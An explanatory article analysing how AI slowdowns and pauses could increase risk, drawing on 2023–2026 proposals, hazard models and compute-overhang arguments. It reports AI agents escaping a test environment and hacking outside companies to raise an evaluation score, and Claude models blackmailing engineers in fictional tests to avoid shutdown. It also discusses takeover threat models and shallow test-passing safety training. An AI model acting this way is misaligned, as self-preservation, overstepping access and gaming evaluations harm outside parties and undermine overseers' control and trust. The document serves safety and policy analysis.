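# Ways precautionary slowdowns of frontier AI could increase risk

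## What an AI slowdown is and what it means for one to increase risk

An AI slowdown is any measure that delays frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, including unreleased ones. A pause is a slowdown that temporarily stops work on new capabilities. People who favour slowing down mostly fear that, before reliable safeguards exist, developers will lose control of very capable systems or someone will use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

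Critics, many of whom share those fears, reply that slowing down can also create dangers. Chips could accumulate outside frontier training and later enable a sudden jump in capability. Frontier development could shift to less careful companies or countries, become secret, or become concentrated among very few developers. How plausible these risks are depends partly on how developers build frontier models, because every slowdown restricts some inputs but not others.

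### How frontier models are made

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. In training, computers run text, code and other data through the network and adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. Developers then train it further on tasks whose answers they can grade. A model's training compute is the total arithmetic used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Using the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference, and it needs much the same chips as training. A company therefore has to divide its chips between serving customers and research, and several slowdown proposals target that division.

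AI progress depends on better methods as well as more chips. Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less compute, and effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A training run of 10^26 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as last year's is equivalent to 3 × 10^26 FLOP at last year's efficiency. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay drafted in 2023 and later posted on the forum LessWrong, adds supporting infrastructure to the list of inputs: tools for very large training runs, and enough able people in one place working on the same problem.

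AI's own contribution to AI research has changed more than any other input. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, divides the research into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. In engineering, the length of the tasks that models can complete has doubled about every seven months. There is less evidence on taste, but on one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

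When IFP wrote, it was unclear how much this was already speeding up progress. Anthropic's tests showed a steeper trend with its recent Mythos models, while the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* that the nonprofit evaluator METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which models build better successors without human guidance. It is the main worry behind the 2026 proposals, though it played little part in the first proposal.

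### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Some 30,000 people signed it. No pause followed, but that September the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, held a debate on the idea. According to *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, everyone taking part thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it could work and whether it would help. The organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month version. Some participants wanted a regulator, some wanted a total stop, and some wanted a pause timed for just before AI became dangerous. Nora Belrose argued against any pause.

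The idea of an AI slowdown became prominent again in the industry in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

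A week later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, released a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), stressed that the signers wanted the option of slowing down and did not call for using it yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

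Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models now, because of AI's growing part in building its successors and because of the Hugging Face incident. He thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan began with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among democratic countries and then a global effort.

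Eleven days after that essay, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter bill. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years, and would pause other advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place. It was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

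On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out principles for legislation. He still rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that on the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. By then, the US government had dismissed Amodei's first essay as a hoax, and the Chinese government had agreed to little beyond a hotline for AI incidents.

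### Forms of slowdown

These proposals differ in what they restrict. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) offers the most detailed set, with four options for the US government. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it the week after the employees' letter. The group would mostly have the government adopt the options in order, from the simplest to the hardest to run.

The first is a pause, in which a company would have to spend all its compute on serving existing models to outside customers, leaving none for training. The group treats this as a stopgap and admits that it would not stop companies from generating training data early and keeping it for later, or human engineers from finding cheaper ways to run models.

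Its second option sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for work on new capabilities. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since most projects are a mixture. The group would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of whatever they run on the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the share to advance capabilities would then pay the whole cost and give its competitors the benefit. Even so, the group assumes in its modelling that the safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. It would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it only once the arrangement was producing more safety than capability.

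The third option, an alternative to the second, would let companies use a model to help build new ones only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then normally get a model before its maker could use it to speed up research. Anthropic has adopted a much milder version, a 14-day wait, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, as The Straits Times noted.

The fourth is a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger from each company's operations, and the government would hold it below a limit such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. AI Futures Project derives that figure from an example in which development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and the ceiling lowers it to about 40%. The limit is very loose. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, their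 combined risk would pass 40% in about 17 months, whereas US aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. The group still considers a well-run ceiling the ideal, because companies would slow down only where slowing reduces danger. It also concedes that the ceiling would depend entirely on the assessors' judgement, which companies would try hard to influence and a hostile government could abuse.

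Two older forms of slowdown, compute caps and licensing, are not on this menu. A compute cap is a legal or agreed upper limit on training compute. Alexander described the usual suggestion in the 2023 debate as a ban on models that used more compute than GPT-4 had. Governments would track advanced chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out. Licensing requires a developer to get approval before it trains or releases a model, as a drug company must before it sells a medicine. The Sanders–Casar bill requires such approval before deployment. Amodei's framework does too, and government testers or licensed third parties could block both releases and internal training under it, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The effect of licensing can range from no slowdown, if approval is quick, to an effective ban, if approval never comes.

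"Pacing", the term most 2026 proposals use, is looser than any of these. IFP would define it as a set of thresholds for moving resources away from any kind of automated research that proves severely dangerous and into safety work or wider use of existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster under such a rule than they do today, but the rule would count as a slowdown if they would have improved even faster without it.

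Who imposes the measure matters as much as its form. A single company can act immediately, without anyone's consent. Anthropic did so when it delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, though people dispute how much good a company does by stopping alone. A single country can bind all the companies within its borders. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain at most about a year this way if China did not follow. The group thinks an agreement among several countries could gain years, possibly decades. Such an agreement would take longer to set up and would need ways to detect cheating by states. It could also leave far more compute idle, available for a rush to develop AI if the agreement broke down.

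### Precaution and countervailing risk

The case for slowing down often rests on the precautionary principle. In its mild form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, the principle says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, who must first show that the activity is safe. The principle is appealing for AI because a catastrophe would be irreversible and nobody can say with confidence how likely one is.

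In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the strong version of the precautionary principle. He argued that every option carries risk, so a rule against taking any unproven risk forbids every option, including the precaution itself. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power for safety may burn more coal. Sunstein still favoured special care against catastrophes, so long as regulators also consider the dangers their precautions create.

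In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out a method for comparing the risk a measure aims to reduce, which they call the target risk, with the risks it creates or enlarges, which they call countervailing risks. A countervailing risk may be of the same kind as the target risk or a different kind, and may fall on the same people or on others. If a pause in one country moves frontier work to a more careless developer abroad, the countervailing risk is loss of control, which is also the target risk, and it threatens the same people. If a licensing system leaves two companies in control of the technology, the countervailing risk is of a different kind, and adding it to the risk of loss of control requires judging how bad each would be.

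Delay can also prolong dangers unrelated to AI. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought it more likely than not that a century without AI would end in catastrophe or steep decline, most likely through engineered pathogens. He still thought short, carefully designed pauses could be worthwhile.

Risk-risk analysis compares the world with a precautionary measure to the world without it. A bad outcome after a pause therefore does not prove that the pause did harm, since the same outcome might have come sooner without it. For an AI slowdown, the two worlds can be compared at the same date or at the same level of capability. At any given date, the world with the slowdown nearly always has weaker and so less dangerous models. Many critics instead compare the worlds at the same level of capability, and ask in which one researchers understand the models better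 when they arrive. If a pause delays a dangerous model by a year but researchers learn nothing in that time, the pause looks good when the worlds are compared by date and useless when they are compared by capability.

### Three claims that critics often run together

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the objection that a pause does net harm from the similar-sounding objection that it helps less than a naive estimate suggests. It sets aside two other objections, about whether campaigning for a pause is a good use of effort. The title refers to compute overhang, which is existing computing power that is not being used for frontier training, so that capabilities could rise quickly once it is.

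Of the two, net harm is much harder to show. According to the essay, the overhang argument for it needs two premises: most progress in making AI safe must come from studying models close to superhuman level, and the rebound after the pause must be so fast that researchers end up with less time on such models than they would have had without it. The essay questions the second premise and starts from a general presumption against any claim that a side effect outweighs the main effect. That presumption is reasonable, but it is weak where the main effect is small. Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would do net harm, because she expected it to push research towards the least careful people and then end abruptly under pressure from rivals.

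The most common complaint about the six-month pause was that it would do little, not that it would increase risk. Most people in the debate thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway.

A third claim is that the measure should be designed differently. For example, the proposal to pause just before AI becomes dangerous was a response to the faults of an immediate six-month pause, since researchers would have better models to study by then. AI Futures Project similarly criticizes its own second option, fixed shares of compute. That option gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, and the group thinks time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and the models can help with safety research.

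A single mechanism can support any of the three claims, depending on how much risk it adds. In the group's example, the ceiling lowers the chance of a takeover from 75% to 40%, a reduction of 35 percentage points. If a side effect left out of the estimate added 10 points, the ceiling would help less than it seemed to but would still be well worth having. The side effect would have to add more than 35 points to make the ceiling harmful on balance. If a change in timing or enforcement could remove the 10 points, they would be a reason to redesign the ceiling rather than drop it.

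## Longer exposure to existing models and the pace of safety research

A slowdown can add risk even if every developer obeys it and no rival takes advantage. If frontier models are already dangerous, slower progress exposes people to that danger for longer. The longer exposure is worthwhile if researchers use the extra time to make later models safer, but not if they learn little.

### State hazard and step hazard

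In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the danger of remaining in a risky state from the danger of taking a risky step. For AI, state hazard is the danger that accumulates each month a model of a given capability exists or is in use, because each month gives it new chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger added by each advance to a more capable model, whose properties nobody yet knows. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step hazard "transition risk", as Damon Binder notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares state hazard to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain, and step hazard to the danger of each stretch climbed.

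A hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over the period is e^(−H), so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If a model carries a hazard of 0.01 a month and stays in use for a year, H is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is about 11%.

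Suppose a company takes twice as long to get from one level of capability to the next, and nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime. The state hazard over that stretch doubles, because the company spends twice as many months there. The step hazard stays the same, because the company makes the same advance. Gan writes the total as

H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

where F is capability, h(F) is the state hazard per month at that capability, t′(F) is the number of months spent per unit of capability, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability. Time appears only in the first integral. On this accounting, slowness does nothing for safety by itself, and whatever benefit a slowdown has must come from what people learn or prepare during it.

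The formula assumes that an advance is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year. Many supporters of a slowdown believe that hurried advances are more dangerous, because companies skip tests or institutions cannot adapt. If they are right, slowing down also lowers step hazard, the danger of each advance, and the formula understates the benefit of a slowdown.

### Gan's model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built the two hazards into a model of a single frontier company. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Total compute doubles every six months, and better AI models speed up the research that produces their successors. Safety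 research builds up knowledge that lowers both hazards by the same proportion for every later AI model.

Gan took the model's main inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example. They are judgments, not estimates, so all the model's results, including those in Gan's companion papers, show only what follows if the judgments are right. The inputs include the group's 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and 40% under a risk ceiling, a full-speed period of 18 months, three frontier companies, and a rival that needs about a year to catch up. Other risk forecasts are much lower. Gan cites a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

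Gan infers the productivity of safety research from the same example. If the whole drop from 75% to 40% comes from a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual safety share and no growth in compute, then each month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan calls this the fitted productivity and varies it, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

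Two further assumptions are that half the hazard at full speed is state hazard and that hazard rises steeply with capability. The monthly rate increases about 250-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20, so three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

### If safety research achieves little

If safety research achieves nothing, two of the AI Futures Project's options make a catastrophe more likely. In Gan's version, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety leave 7.7% for capability research, and the 18-month period lengthens to 30 months. The probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, from 75% to about 80%.

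A lag on the models used for research raises the probability more, by 16.8 points to about 92%. Gan's lag is 21 months, compared with nine in the group's example, because Gan set each rule to cause the same one-year delay. The lag slows research most when the frontier has recently moved fastest, which is near the end, so the added months are spent with the most dangerous models.

The direction of the effect does not depend on the numbers used. Gan proves that if safety research achieves nothing and there is any state hazard, a constant limit on the share of compute for capability research always raises the cumulative hazard. The same holds if research achieves very little. Pauses can be an exception, because compute keeps growing during a pause and the company may then pass through the later stages faster.

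The risk ceiling can also make catastrophe more likely. In Gan's scenario, it starts to slow the company only after month 13, when models are already dangerous. At the fitted productivity, it delays the company by a year. At half that productivity, the delay is 25 months and the probability of catastrophe rises by 6.6 points. Small monthly risks add up over such a long delay. Even over 30 months, Gan's ceiling, a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies, would permit a total risk of 77%.

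This result depends heavily on the assumptions, though. When Gan doubled the full-speed period to 36 months, the ceiling at half productivity lowered the risk very slightly. Gan also tried ten versions of how safety research might work. Minimum compute shares and a pause that moved capability compute into safety research both lowered the probability of catastrophe in every version, by 15 to 71 and 21 to 68 percentage points respectively. The ceiling's effect ranged from a rise of 24 points to a fall of 74. Rules that put compute into safety research early reduced risk most reliably, and rules that delayed development late did so least reliably.

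### If safety research is productive

Under the safest policy Gan describes, the company first spends a year using all its compute for safety research, without advancing capabilities. It then follows the same development path it would have taken at full speed, one year later.

Because the company's compute quadruples in a year, the number of chips that made up half its stock at the start makes up only an eighth 12 months later. With that eighth, the company can do the same capability research as before and reach every milestone exactly 12 months after its original date. It can keep using the other seven eighths for safety research.

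At the fitted value for the productivity of safety research, this policy lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 2%. If safety research is only 0.69 times as productive, the probability under the policy is 8%. Comparing that 8% with 75% if anything understates the policy's benefit, because the probability at full speed would be above 75% if safety research were that weak.

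Gan's threshold of 0.69 is the lowest research productivity, as a fraction of the fitted value, at which this policy stays under the risk ceiling. No policy could stay under it if productivity were below 0.57. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At the fitted productivity, with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. The company has 30 months, so it could still finish in time with research only 0.57 times as productive. Gan does not know whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

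Customers are hit severely, with no service at all for 30 months, though Gan puts the loss at only 13% of the value of five years of service because so much of that value comes late. Gan's model also takes the growth of compute as given, but a real company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for the chips that make the repeat easy. A milder version, which relies on the full fitted productivity, has 7.5 months of pure safety research and then leaves customers about 39% of compute. It also brings the risk down to 8%, and customers lose 4.1% of five-year service value.

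Safety research can also grow without any slowdown if it uses compute that would otherwise serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. Within that limit, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any model. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. When the initial risk is 25%, taking compute only from customers lowers it to 14%.

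That near-tie depends on how much of a company's compute serves customers. If capability research uses more than about 64% of the company's compute, it becomes the better source of compute for safety research. According to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so a slowdown may be the better way for that company to free up compute for safety research.

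### Whether safety research stalls without new models

All these results depend on how much researchers could learn during a slowdown. In the 2023 debate, Belrose argued that they would learn very little. Much of safety research is alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend. She thought this work depends on feedback, with researchers observing how a model behaves, correcting it and testing it again. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. In her view, researchers would need new models to find new problems and test solutions to them.

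Belrose cited the years before GPT-3's release in 2020 as evidence. Alignment researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. She judged that this work had helped very little and had spread misleading ideas. She expected a pause to bring back the same conditions, and plausible but false theories to become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them. She also thought alignment and capability research were almost inseparable. Regulators enforcing a pause might therefore have to approve safety projects one by one, which would slow safety research further.

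The historical comparison is weaker than it looks because researchers before 2020 had no capable models, whereas researchers during a pause would keep the ones they had. The comparison shows that alignment research goes badly without anything to study, but not how soon researchers run out of things to learn from a model they already have.

Amodei shares Belrose's premise but draws the opposite conclusion for 2026. He compared studying the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, safety research has become much more productive since 2023, and a slowdown now could achieve far more than one then. However, his plan lets training continue at a slower pace, so it does not depend on researchers learning from the same models for years.

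Some of the best evidence on this disagreement comes from Amodei's company, Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) examines a failure in the Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The experiments mainly used two models that already existed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or their base models.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such examples to about 1%. The team then tried quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader automated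 audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

This counts against the claim that alignment research stalls without new models. The researchers found better methods by retraining existing models, and Anthropic says that safety training with these methods has substantially improved its models since Claude Opus 4.5. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide a similar example in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents about how the models were meant to behave. They found that two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. The method also greatly reduced misbehaviour of the kind Kutasov's team studied.

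But the way the problem came to light supports Belrose. Almost all of Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chat, which had been enough for earlier models that people mostly used for chat. It was not enough once models began to act on their own with software tools. If development had stopped at chatbots, researchers might well have thought their methods worked. Today's models may likewise have problems that will only become visible in stronger ones.

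The results are also hard to convert into Gan's terms, because a fall from 22% to 3% on a fictional test does not mean that the risk of catastrophe fell by the same factor. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on situations like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer could therefore spend a slowdown improving its test scores and end up with models that are little safer and whose faults are harder to detect.

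How much researchers learn also depends on what a slowdown allows. The AI Futures Project's emergency pause, which leaves no compute for training, would rule out retraining experiments like those at Anthropic. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed during such a pause, mostly from watching models in use. It grows at 2.16 times its usual speed if a slowdown instead moves compute from capability research to safety research.

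### When to pause

A month's pause reduces total risk if the knowledge gained removes more future hazard than the wait adds. Gan writes the net saving as mA − w, where m is the proportion of later hazard that a month of research removes, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the current model. At the start of the scenario, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause at the usual safety share saves about 0.117 of cumulative hazard. The saving shrinks as models become more dangerous and less of the path remains, and from about month 16 of 18 a pause increases total risk.

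The case for pausing just before AI becomes dangerous assumes that stronger models teach researchers more. Gan tested that assumption by modelling a 12-month pause in which capability compute moves to safety research. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the best time to pause is still the very beginning. The best date moves to month 9 only if half of what researchers learn from early models also no longer applies to the final ones. Pausing then lowers the probability of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Even in the case most favourable to waiting, choosing the right date matters much less than pausing at all.

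In many of the scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then pause briefly before releasing it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to make only moderate progress until the AGI system exists. Once researchers can examine it directly and use it in their work, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. The best pause therefore often lasts months or a few years.

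Bostrom and Gan disagree partly because they make different assumptions about the danger during a pause. In Bostrom's basic model, the AGI itself adds no danger during this time because it has not yet been released at scale and researchers study it under constraints. In Gan's model, a late pause is harmful because the existing AI system is already dangerous. The risk of pausing therefore depends heavily on how well companies can contain a very capable system before release. AI agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment in 2026, which suggests that containment is unreliable.

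Bostrom also addresses a different question from Gan, because he considers only the interests of people alive today, for whom delay means more deaths from disease and ageing. He calculates that if AGI could extend average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching it at once would lengthen people's expected lives even if it had a 96% chance of killing everyone. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note that he had planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk but left it for future work. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent.

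One of Bostrom's findings does apply here. Very slow safety progress generally favours an earlier launch because waiting gains little, and very fast progress does too because a short wait is enough. The longest delays make sense when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves, the best choice in his model is never to launch, so slow safety progress is not always a reason to launch sooner.

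Bostrom also says that a pause could do harm by prolonging exposure to the dangers of existing AI, which more advanced AI might have helped to reduce. That would be true only if developers could control the more advanced AI.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that stopping technological progress leaves people exposed indefinitely to any dangerous technology that already exists, whereas earlier economic models often treated stagnation as perfectly safe. Faster growth can bring protective technologies sooner, and it makes societies richer and so more willing to pay for safety. The paper concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high. The 2024 version also argues that acceleration shortens the time spent at each level of technology, though it can still raise risk if policy fails badly enough.

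This is a strong argument against a permanent halt that leaves dangerous models in use. It is much weaker against a pause of a year or two, because the best rate of progress could be above zero and still far below AI's present pace. The argument also concerns the speed of technology as a whole, as Gan notes, whereas most of the 2026 proposals would change its direction by moving effort from capability research to safety research.

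## How unused computing power could make progress jump after a pause

When a pause stops companies from training stronger models, factories can usually keep making chips. Companies may therefore have far more computing power when training resumes than when it stopped. With this "compute overhang", which critics of pausing fear, they could make years of progress in a few months.

The older phrase "hardware overhang" described a world with plenty of powerful computers but no software capable of general intelligence. If someone found such software, they could immediately run it on a huge scale, whether or not anyone had paused AI development.

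### The argument and its premises

The argument assumes that computing power keeps growing during the pause, that companies use it for training as soon as the pause ends, and that their models then improve much faster than they would have otherwise. It also assumes that rapid improvement is more dangerous than gradual improvement, because developers have less time to find and fix the faults of one model before the next arrives.

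Belrose's 2023 case against pausing relied heavily on the danger of a fast takeoff, in which one or a few AI systems abruptly become much more capable. She attributed almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to this scenario. When progress is gradual, each model is only slightly stronger than the last, and developers can use a well-tested model to help check the new one. After a sudden jump, the new model may be much smarter than every person and every trusted AI that could check it, so developers might have only one chance to get it right. Belrose thought even a moderate jump was considerably riskier than smooth progress.

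She also expected progress to be gradual if governments left it alone, because each further improvement needs a much larger increase in training compute. But those diminishing returns would also make a jump after a pause smaller. A company that came back with 16 times as much compute would build models much less than 16 times as capable.

She expected chips to keep improving because most proposals for a pause, including the 2023 open letter, left out chip development. Governments would find chip development harder to stop, because consumer electronics and many kinds of scientific and commercial work use the same chips.

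### How much computing power would build up

In Gan's scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months, so it grows to 4 times its original size after a one-year pause and 16 times after two years. This rate matches the growth in the compute used to train AI models, which has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Training compute grew because chips improved, companies added new chips to those they already had, and they spent more each year. A pause would affect each of these differently.

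Better chips would explain only a small part of such a jump. Belrose cited data in which the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that pace it grows 16-fold in ten years, but training compute normally grows that much in two years.

Suppose a company bought 300 units of computing power over the past year, raising its total from 100 to 400. If it buys the same number of the same chips in each year of a two-year pause, it ends with 1,000 units, or 2.5 times what it had when the pause began. If chips improve at the rate Belrose cited, the same spending brings the total to about 1,320 units, or 3.3 times the starting amount. The company would have to increase its spending steeply in both years to reach 6,400 units, the full 16-fold increase.

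Spending is also what a pause is most likely to reduce. Companies that cannot train new models have less reason to buy chips, and chip makers then have less reason to invest in new designs and factories. But companies also need chips to serve customers. If demand for existing models keeps growing, so will the stock of chips, and companies can switch some of them to training when the pause ends. Under the AI Futures Project's emergency pause, all compute would serve customers, so an overhang could build up even with no chips idle. To use it, a company would have to take chips away from paying customers, which would probably limit how many it moved at once.

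More computing power also makes existing models more useful during the pause. Cheaper computing makes it more practical for a model to make many attempts at a problem, compare them and check its own work. AI can therefore keep improving under a ban on training, although people would at least see these gains arrive gradually. Better training methods might accumulate too, since limits on training compute alone are unlikely to slow their development dramatically, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025).

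Governments could also restrain the growth of compute. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an international agreement, countries use a cap-and-trade system to hold that growth to one doubling a year, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan. At that rate, compute would grow 4-fold during a two-year pause, compared with 16-fold if it doubled twice a year.

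### What happens when training resumes

A large stock of chips does not guarantee a jump. According to *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, limits on training compute lead to rapid progress later only under two conditions. First, the limits must end suddenly or companies must find a way around them. Second, progress must be able to catch up with where it would have been without them. A limit could end suddenly if it expired, if a court struck it down, or if a foreign breakthrough alarmed the government into lifting it.

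Suppose capability normally rises by one point a year and companies pause for two years at level 10. If they resume at the old rate, they reach 11 a year after the pause ends and stay two years behind the old trend permanently. If they catch up with the trend within that year, they reach 13, making three years' progress in one. They would rise above the trend only if they passed 13, the level they would have reached by then without the pause.

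AI Impacts expects companies to recover some but not all of the lost ground, and does not know how much. One way to think about this is to ask how good a model would have been if it had been trained in 2018 with as much compute as OpenAI later used for GPT-4. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute was the main thing missing, and a company with a large stock of chips could catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, the methods and experience of the intervening years mattered too, and chips cannot replace them. For example, a training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the company had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier.

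AI progress also drives further progress, because better models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, generate useful data and help with research. A pause weakens all of these effects, so AI Impacts considers a full return to the trend line even less realistic. The growing role of AI in AI research adds to that doubt, because a paused company goes without the help that better models would have given it. Once the company resumed, though, it would start to get that help, and progress could become very fast even from a lower starting point.

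How much of its lead a company loses by pausing also depends on whether it can catch up afterward. If a leading company can return to the trend line, it can regain its lead, although a rival might overtake it in the meantime. If it can only resume at the old rate, it causes no jump, but its lead shrinks by the length of the pause. Critics sometimes object both that a pause leads to a dangerous jump and that the pausing company loses its lead for good, but for any one company, the stronger one objection is, the weaker the other is.

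Extra chips alone would not lift companies above the trend line, because without a pause they would have had at least as many chips and better models. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of Ord's views, describes one possible way progress could exceed the trend, which is that a moratorium could leave many developers crowded just below the permitted level, ready to race when it lifts. Unless something like this happens, the best model at any given date will be no stronger than it would have been without the pause, and the danger of an overhang will come entirely from how fast capabilities rise.

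AI Impacts compares two years of steady progress with two years of no progress followed by the same total progress all at once. It favours steady progress, because time is more valuable when models are close to being very dangerous. But the comparison assumes that both paths reach the same point at the same time. A company that only partly catches up after a pause would reach dangerous models later, and that delay may be worth having even if progress is faster just before then.

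### When catching up lowers risk

Gan calculates the effect of extra compute in the case least favourable to a pause, where researchers learn nothing from pausing. A company at capability level a stops capability research for δ months, then resumes it with the same share of its compute as before. Because its total compute kept growing during the pause, the company passes through every later level faster than it would have without pausing.

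Research would speed up less than compute grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same scenario and assumes that quadrupling the compute for research only doubles its pace. After a two-year pause, there would therefore be 16 times as much compute, but research would be only 4 times as fast.

With compute quadrupling every year, research capacity doubles every year. If γ is its monthly growth rate, the total capacity a company has used by month t is proportional to e^(γt) − 1. A pause that starts in month z loses the amount

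C = e^(γz) × (e^(γδ) − 1)

and the company must make up that amount before it reaches any later level. A level that would have arrived in month t₀ now arrives in month t₁, where

e^(γt₁) = e^(γt₀) + C

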